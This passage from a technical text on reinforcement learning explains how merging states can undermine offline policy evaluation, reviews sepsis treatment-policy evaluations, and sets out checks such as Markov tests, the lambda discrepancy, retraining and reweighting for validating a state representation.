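When every state can be told apart, evaluating a target policy requires data from the states it visits. Theorists measure this coverage by the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy reaches a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when states are merged, the amount of data needed depends instead on coverage in the merged model, which can be far worse.

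The example has $H$ steps, and at each step the agent can be in one of three states, two of which the evaluator merges. Under the target policy, the agent soon leaves the merged pair for good. In the data, however, most visits to the pair are to the state where the target policy's action keeps the agent in the pair. The merged model therefore predicts that, under the target policy, the agent stays in the pair with probability at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ at each step.

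With $H = 20$, that is 86 per cent. After ten steps, the model still puts at least 11 per cent of the target policy's episodes in the pair, although the target policy never actually reaches that situation. The evaluator needs records of it, but the data contain almost none, because the behaviour policy's share there roughly halves at every step and is at most about 0.1 per cent by then.

In this example, the coverage ratio grows no faster than $H^3$ in the original problem but exponentially with $H$ in the merged model. Jia and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, complete records don't help any more than separate single steps. Their result applies when the evaluator's candidate value functions cannot distinguish the merged states, even if one candidate is exactly right. Easier problems may need much less data, but a team that checks coverage only in the detailed state can wrongly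 conclude that it has enough.

### What the sepsis estimates are worth

Gottesman and colleagues tested the main evaluation methods on sepsis records. They used 750 clusters and rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, as in the AI Clinician, but set the discount factor to 0.95 per window. In each of 50 trials, they learned a policy from a random 80 per cent of the patients and estimated its value on the rest.

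On this scale, one can check an estimate by hand. The average stay was 13 windows, so discounting reduces the final reward to $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$ of its size. At the observed mortality of 21 per cent, the doctors' policy is worth about $0.51 \times (79 - 21) \approx 30$. If nobody died, the value would be about 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and an average stay of about seven windows.

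The unweighted versions of importance sampling produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted versions gave plausible values but were too noisy to rank the policies. A weighted doubly robust estimate seemed to favour the learned policy over the doctors', but it relies partly on the over-optimistic model, and the advantage disappeared when the team used weighted importance sampling without the model.

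That last method gave the highest value to never treating anyone. Only patients who had never received fluids or vasopressors kept a nonzero weight, and they were less ill to begin with. The 750 clusters did not capture enough of this difference to correct for it, so the problem in the severity example also occurs in real records.

On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight for the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 windows, so they were also unusual. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each cluster, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

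Some studies avoid weights and plot mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. If patients who received the recommended dose died least often, the policy seems good. Gottesman and colleagues found the expected dip at zero for their learned policy, but also for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels were tiny compared with the highest, so nearly any recommendation was close to no treatment.

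Recent estimates have some of the same problems. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compares several policies on 500 held-out patients. The doubly robust estimate was negative for a random policy and one of the learned policies, while the fitted Q-evaluation estimate was positive for both. Only one policy beat the doctors on both estimates. The effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the doctors' practice. A confounder missing from the records could also bias both estimates in the same direction.

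Anyone can run a policy in a simulator built from patient records and count the survivors, but someone has to decide what happens after treatments that doctors rarely gave. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator with 713 clustered patient states and 25 treatments. The records support only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment. By default, the simulator treats each of the others as an average of the treatments that doctors did use in that state. An alternative setting assumes that the patient dies.

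A policy that treats at random has a survival rate of 78.0 per cent under the first rule, almost the same as the doctors' 78.2. Under the second rule, its survival rate falls to 0.8 per cent and the doctors' falls to 41.6. Alif and colleagues therefore calculate a range for each policy and accept a comparison only if the ranges don't overlap. Among pairs of policies in which at least one uses rare treatments, only 6.6 per cent meet this standard without further assumptions.

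They then tested the method on a second sepsis simulator, whose true dynamics they knew. When they estimated the model from its simulated records with all variables visible, 7.5 per cent of the accepted comparisons were wrong. Hiding whether the patient had diabetes raised this to 43.7 per cent. Hiding blood glucose as well lowered it to 9.8 per cent, so once diabetes was hidden, the description that included glucose did much worse than the one without it. The ranges allow for unknown treatment effects, but they are calculated for a fixed definition of the states and can't reveal an error in that definition.

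Recording severity does not fully solve the problem either. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a learned policy for preventing further strokes on records of 44,894 patients, with 421 variables in the state, including measures of severity. Importance sampling was useless, with an effective sample size of 0.21 per cent. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated a small advantage over the doctors of 0.0069, which was barely statistically significant. Adding a penalty for early deterioration to the reward raised the advantage to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

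Rhee then subtracted from the final reward a forecast of each patient's outcome based only on their initial condition. The forecast is the same whatever the treatment, so subtracting it cannot change the true difference between two policies. But the estimated advantage fell from 0.0069 to 0.0033, and adjusting the deterioration penalty the same way left 0.0025. Neither figure was statistically significant. The adjusted reward also omitted a separate penalty for death, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the forecast may not explain the whole change. Still, an advantage that depends this much on how the reward is defined is weak evidence that the policy would help patients.

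## Checking a representation before trusting the policy

A representation can fail in several ways, and no single test detects them all. The first check below needs little more than documents and a few experts, while the last needs detailed records or a simulator. A designer can run all of them before deployment, but an outside reviewer can usually run only some and should ask the designer for the rest.

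The four-state task is useful for testing each check because we know the right answer. Deleting Y merges two states with different values, so Q-learning settles on a policy that earns 2 instead of 3.

### List what the state leaves out

For every step that discards information, such as choosing variables, averaging over a time window or clustering, the designer lists pairs of cases that the step makes look the same. The designer can make a first list from the documentation alone. With the raw records, a program can also search each cluster for the cases that differ most in the dropped variables.

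Domain experts then say, for each pair, whether they would act differently in the two cases and whether they would expect a different outcome from the same action. In the four-state task, an expert would choose dashed in both X=1 states, so only the second question exposes the problem.

Experts can also draw a graph showing which variables directly affect which others. Xu and colleagues prove that a valid state must contain every variable that directly affects the reward, along with certain earlier variables that affect the next state. Y directly affects the reward when X=1, so under this rule it must be added back to the state. The proof assumes that the graph is correct and omits no common causes.

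Such a list can catch omissions like one in sepsis treatment systems. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) point out that three earlier deep-learning systems left past treatment out of the patient's state. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment benefit less from more, because too much fluid can build up in the lungs and vasopressors can harm the heart and blood vessels. Doctors therefore tend to hold back. Without the treatment history, these patients' poor outcomes make holding back look worse than it is. When Lu and colleagues removed the history from their own system, it recommended vasopressors at every time step.

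A designer can also check whether clusters reflect facts that were not used to build them. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a review, describes a study that compared the diagnosis codes of patients in different clusters. Different codes across clusters are reassuring, but patients within a cluster may still need different treatment, and this kind of check will miss any difference that nobody recorded or thought to compare.

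### Test whether an ignored variable changes the best action

Jong and Stone test whether a variable matters by comparing ground states that differ only in that variable. If the same action is best in all of them, a policy can ignore the variable in those states.

A single run of Q-learning is too noisy for this. At (X=1, Y=1) both actions pay 3, but in one run their learned values were 3.00 for solid and 2.60 for dashed. Since dashed is better at (X=1, Y=0), that run would wrongly suggest that the best action depends on Y. Jong and Stone therefore run Q-learning 25 times on the detailed states. For each state $s$ and each pair of actions, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normally distributed values, gives a number $p_{s,a,a'}$. It is close to 0 if $a$ is clearly worse than $a'$. They combine these numbers into

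$$p = \max_a \min_s \min_{a' \neq a} p_{s,a,a'}$$

where $s$ runs over the states that differ only in the ignored variable. Each action gets its worst result in any of those states, and the highest of these scores counts. If $p$ is below 0.05, the test concludes that no action is best in all of them. In the four-state task, $p$ was 0.37 and 0.73 for ignoring Y, and at most 0.001 for ignoring X.

They also tested whether the passenger's destination matters in a version of Taxi with random slips and changes of destination, using about 75,000 steps per run. With the passenger waiting at one corner, $p$ was above 0.17 in all 25 squares. With the passenger on board, $p$ was at most 0.0004 in 21 squares. In the other four, driving north is optimal for every destination.

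Testing every state is impractical in larger problems, so Jong and Stone tested only those visited on 20 trips and trained a classifier to cover the rest. One of the classifier's rules wrongly ignored the taxi's row whenever the taxi was in the rightmost column with a passenger. The row matters there if the passenger wants to go to the top right corner.

Repeated runs usually require a simulator. Jong and Stone's alternative uses the data from one run to estimate how likely different transition models are, then samples models and solves each one. The share of sampled models in which $a$ is at least as good as $a'$ replaces the Wilcoxon result. This takes less data but more computation.

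A high $p$ may only mean that the test had too little data to find a difference. More importantly, Y passes the test even though deleting it reduces the reward by a third. The designer should therefore use the same runs to compare the best Q-values of the merged states, which were 3.00 and 0.99 in the single run above. If both the best action and its value match, planning on the merged states is safe.

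*Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Laber, 2023) sets a stricter standard, the smallest set of variables that keeps the process Markov and leaves the reward function unchanged. This standard would keep Y. With enough data, the paper's method finds the right set, but only if the original variables make the process Markov.

### Test whether the past still helps

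Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test the Markov property with two predictors. One predicts the next state $S_{t+1}$ from the current state and action, $X_t$. The other works backwards and predicts the previous state and action, $X_{t-1}$, from $X_t$. If the state is Markov, the errors of the two predictors are unrelated, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(S_{t+1}) - \hat f(X_t)\big)\big(g(X_{t-1}) - \hat g(X_t)\big)\Big] = 0$$

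Here $f$ and $g$ are randomly chosen wave functions, and $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ are the predictions. If the Markov property holds, the average is zero even if one of the two predictors is wrong. The test uses 100 random pairs of functions and several time gaps, and rejects the Markov property if the largest average is too large to be due to chance.

The test needs many recorded sequences, or at least two long ones. It assumes that a fixed behaviour policy chose the actions using only the current state, which is doubtful for doctors who can see more than the records show. The tested variables should also include the reward. In the four-state task without Y, X=1 always follows X=0, so a test on X alone finds no problem. With rewards included, the first action helps to predict the second reward.

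Shi and colleagues use the test to choose how much history to include in the state. They applied it to eight weeks of hourly data, including glucose, meals, exercise and insulin, from six people with diabetes. States covering one, two and three hours failed, with p-values of 0, 0 and 0.001. Four hours passed at their threshold of 0.01, with a p-value of 0.068, but would have failed at 0.1. They tried ten lengths of history, and the policy learned with four hours had the highest estimated value, at −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour and −59.6 for ten. Six patients are too few to make the smaller differences convincing.

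They also tried a problem that no fixed window can make Markov. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and each time the agent listens, it hears the correct side with probability 0.7. At a threshold of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost all settings, but less often with longer windows. When the state included the tiger's true position, false alarms stayed near the intended rate. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, especially with little data.

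### Compare two estimates of the same value

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a check based on value. One estimate of a policy's Q-values uses the next reward plus the learned value of the next state, as Q-learning does. The other uses the full return that followed. A parameter $\lambda$ moves between these two methods, from 0 for the first to 1 for the second. On Markov states, all values of $\lambda$ lead to the same Q-values. The lambda discrepancy measures how far two of them differ:

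$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(x,a) \sim \pi}\Big[\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(x,a) - Q^{\lambda_2}(x,a)\big)^2\Big]}$$

Suppose a policy in the four-state task chooses its first action with a fair coin and then takes dashed. Without Y, the average value of X=1 is 2. The one-step estimates for the first action are 2 for solid and 3 for dashed, but the full returns are 3 for solid and 2 for dashed, so the two methods rank the actions in opposite orders.

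Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, almost all policies do. But a sample from the learned policy may still show none. If the agent always takes the dashed action, both estimates for dashed are 2, and there are no data on the solid action. If the agent tries solid in one episode out of twenty, the estimates for solid are 1.1 and 3. The overall discrepancy is only about 0.3, because solid is rare, so a reviewer should also look at the difference between the two estimates for each action.

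The check needs recorded rewards and value estimates that have nearly converged. It also misses problems in which the errors cancel. In one example by Allen and colleagues, an agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they match and down if they don't. Without memory, every observation has an expected return of zero under every policy, so the discrepancy is zero. Almost any random one-bit memory breaks the symmetry and reveals the problem, so repeating the check with a little memory is worthwhile.

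### Treat a low violation score with caution

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler models then predict the remaining error, one from the current step alone and the other from the current step and the two before it. The score is the share of the current-step model's squared error that the three-step model removes.

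Mysore added increasingly correlated noise to the observations in 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The score rose with the correlation in seven, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. In simple tasks, the random forest could fit the noise, so the second stage had nothing left to detect. A low score therefore does not show that a state is Markov, and the method has no proven error rates.

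The score worked better when Mysore hid the velocities in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart. With data from a trained policy, the score was 0.42, and giving the agent two earlier observations raised its reward from 43 to the maximum of 500. With data from a random policy, the score was only 0.002. In the four-state task, by contrast, a problem shows up in data from random actions but not in data from the learned policy, so a reviewer should run Markov checks on both kinds of data.

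### Why a pass does not certify the optimum

A representation can be Markov and still rule out the best policy, as in the earlier task where the environment drew a new hidden state at every step. With enough data, the merged state in that task would pass Shi and colleagues' test, and its lambda discrepancy would be zero. Allen and colleagues treat such merges as equivalent to an ordinary MDP, which is correct for predicting values but leaves out the reward an agent could earn if it saw the hidden state.

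A representation can fail a test without losing any reward. Shi and colleagues' test would eventually reject the merge in Hutter's example, even though that merge loses no reward. The lambda discrepancy would stay at zero for the same merge.

High or stable returns under the learned policy don't rule out a better policy, since they don't show what other policies would earn. In a large version of RockSample, an exploration game with unreliable sensors, Allen and colleagues' baseline agents quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. Their training curve would look like that of an agent that had finished learning. Agents also trained to reduce the lambda discrepancy found better policies.

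### Retrain and compare the actions

Next, the reviewer repeats the training with a different random seed, number of clusters, time step or encoder, and applies all the resulting policies to the same held-out cases. The reviewer then compares the recommended actions as well as the estimated values. This check requires the training data and code, but no simulator.

Lu and colleagues trained treatment policies on records of 7,956 sepsis patients. Changing only the random seed left the estimated values similar but changed how often the policy recommended each vasopressor dose. They also compared two standard encoders for patient histories, LSTM and GRU, and knew of no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. The GRU policy recommended fluids much more often. Moving from one-hour to four-hour steps made the LSTM policy recommend nonzero vasopressor doses 40 per cent more often and the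 GRU policy recommend the highest fluid dose more than twice as often.

*An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2020) compared seven encoders and scored the resulting policies by weighted importance sampling. These scores help in choosing an encoder, but two policies with similar scores may recommend different treatments for the same patient.

Lu and colleagues compared how often each policy chose each action overall. Two policies can match on this measure and still disagree about most patients, so policies should also be compared case by case. In the k-means reruns, this comparison showed that policies agreed on about a quarter of choices. Comparing subgroups also helps. Lu and colleagues' policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to less severely ill patients, yet they rarely gave the sickest patients the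 high doses that doctors commonly used.

Disagreement may be harmless if several actions are almost equally good. Agreement can mislead, because every version may share the same mistake. For example, in the four-state task without Y, Q-learning settles on dashed with any seed. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many changes of method, then having experts and epidemiologists examine those separately.

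### Change the weights

A reviewer who has the detailed records can change how much each ground state counts within its abstract state, refit the model and see whether the policy changes. In the earlier example, action $a$ pays 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while $b$ always pays 4. If the two states start with equal shares, halving the weight of the first state's records switches the recommendation from $a$ to $b$. A policy that changes this easily should not be used on a new population without re-estimating the shares.

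Reweighting the cases catches errors that come from the mix of cases, but it can miss errors that come from who received which action. In the earlier example, doubling or halving the weight of all severe cases still leaves "never treat" ahead. The reviewer also has to reweight the data so that severe cases make up the same share of treated and untreated patients, and this reverses the recommendation.

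Predicted values are worth checking even if the actions stay the same. In the four-state task, the predicted total reward ranges from 2 to 4 depending on the weights, although the policy always earns 2. A prediction that varies this much suggests that the merged states have different values.

### Evaluate on a finer description

The last check is to evaluate the policy using variables that its state representation omits. With a simulator, the designer runs the policy in the detailed environment. With records, the analyst restores the dropped variables, re-estimates the behaviour policy from the finer states, and reports the effective sample size and the results for each subgroup. In the severity example, this corrects the overestimate for "never treat".

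The analyst should also learn a second policy on the finer states and evaluate both policies there. In the four-state task, evaluating the deployed policy with Y restored gives 2, the same value the refitted coarse model predicts. The loss is visible only when that policy is compared with one that earns 3, and this comparison requires data with episodes that begin with solid.

With few records, the finer policy may do worse because its estimates are noisier. Jiang and colleagues' test for choosing between two abstractions takes this into account. They show that it starts to reject the coarse abstraction when there is roughly enough data for their error bound to favour the finer one. If the test keeps the coarse abstraction, there may be too little data to support the finer one. Neither comparison can correct for a variable that nobody recorded.

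### What existing documentation asks for

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) reported that mechanisms for auditing reinforcement learning systems before and after deployment were missing. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template that fills part of this gap. Developers use it to describe the states and observations, how they measure them and when those measurements are valid. Where applicable, they should also compare the behaviour that results from different choices of state, which is close to the retraining check above. A log records later changes and the reasons for them.

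The template does not require developers to list the cases that the state merges, test for the Markov property or run an evaluation on finer states. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* does say that developers must verify the Markov property of a learned representation. A reviewer could add these checks to the template's evaluation section and require the developer to repeat them whenever the reward, population or encoder changes.

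### Which check for which failure

| Failure | Check most likely to reveal it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged states call for different actions | Expert review, then Jong and Stone's test | List of merged cases; repeated runs on detailed states |
| Merged states share a best action but differ in value | Comparison of their best Q-values; lambda discrepancy | Detailed states, or exploratory data with full returns |
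| The state omits relevant history | Shi and colleagues' test, with rewards included | Many or long recorded sequences |
| The state omits a factor that changes independently at each step | Comparison with a policy learned on finer states | Records of that factor, or a simulator |
| The recommendation depends on the mix of cases | Changing the weights | Detailed records |
| People who chose the recorded actions saw more than the learner | Equal weights across actions; finer evaluation | Records of what those people saw |
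| Several policies fit the data about equally well | Retraining and comparing actions case by case | Training data and code |
| The learned policy avoids situations that would expose an error | Repeating the checks on exploratory data | A simulator or safe experiments |
| A summary drops a user's rule | Comparing the agent's actions before and after compaction | Full histories and a test environment |

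A reviewer who can only query the finished policy can change one input at a time and see whether the action changes, but cannot tell whether it should change. A reviewer who also has the abstract states, actions and rewards can retrain the policy and test whether the abstract states are Markov, but still cannot tell which ground states share a label, in what proportions, or how their outcomes differ. In the severity example, an analyst whose records omitted severity could not determine whether "never treat" was better than the doctors' own choices, even knowing how often doctors treated each group. The reviewer therefore needs the raw data to establish the policy's value loss, or even that it improves on the policy it would replace.
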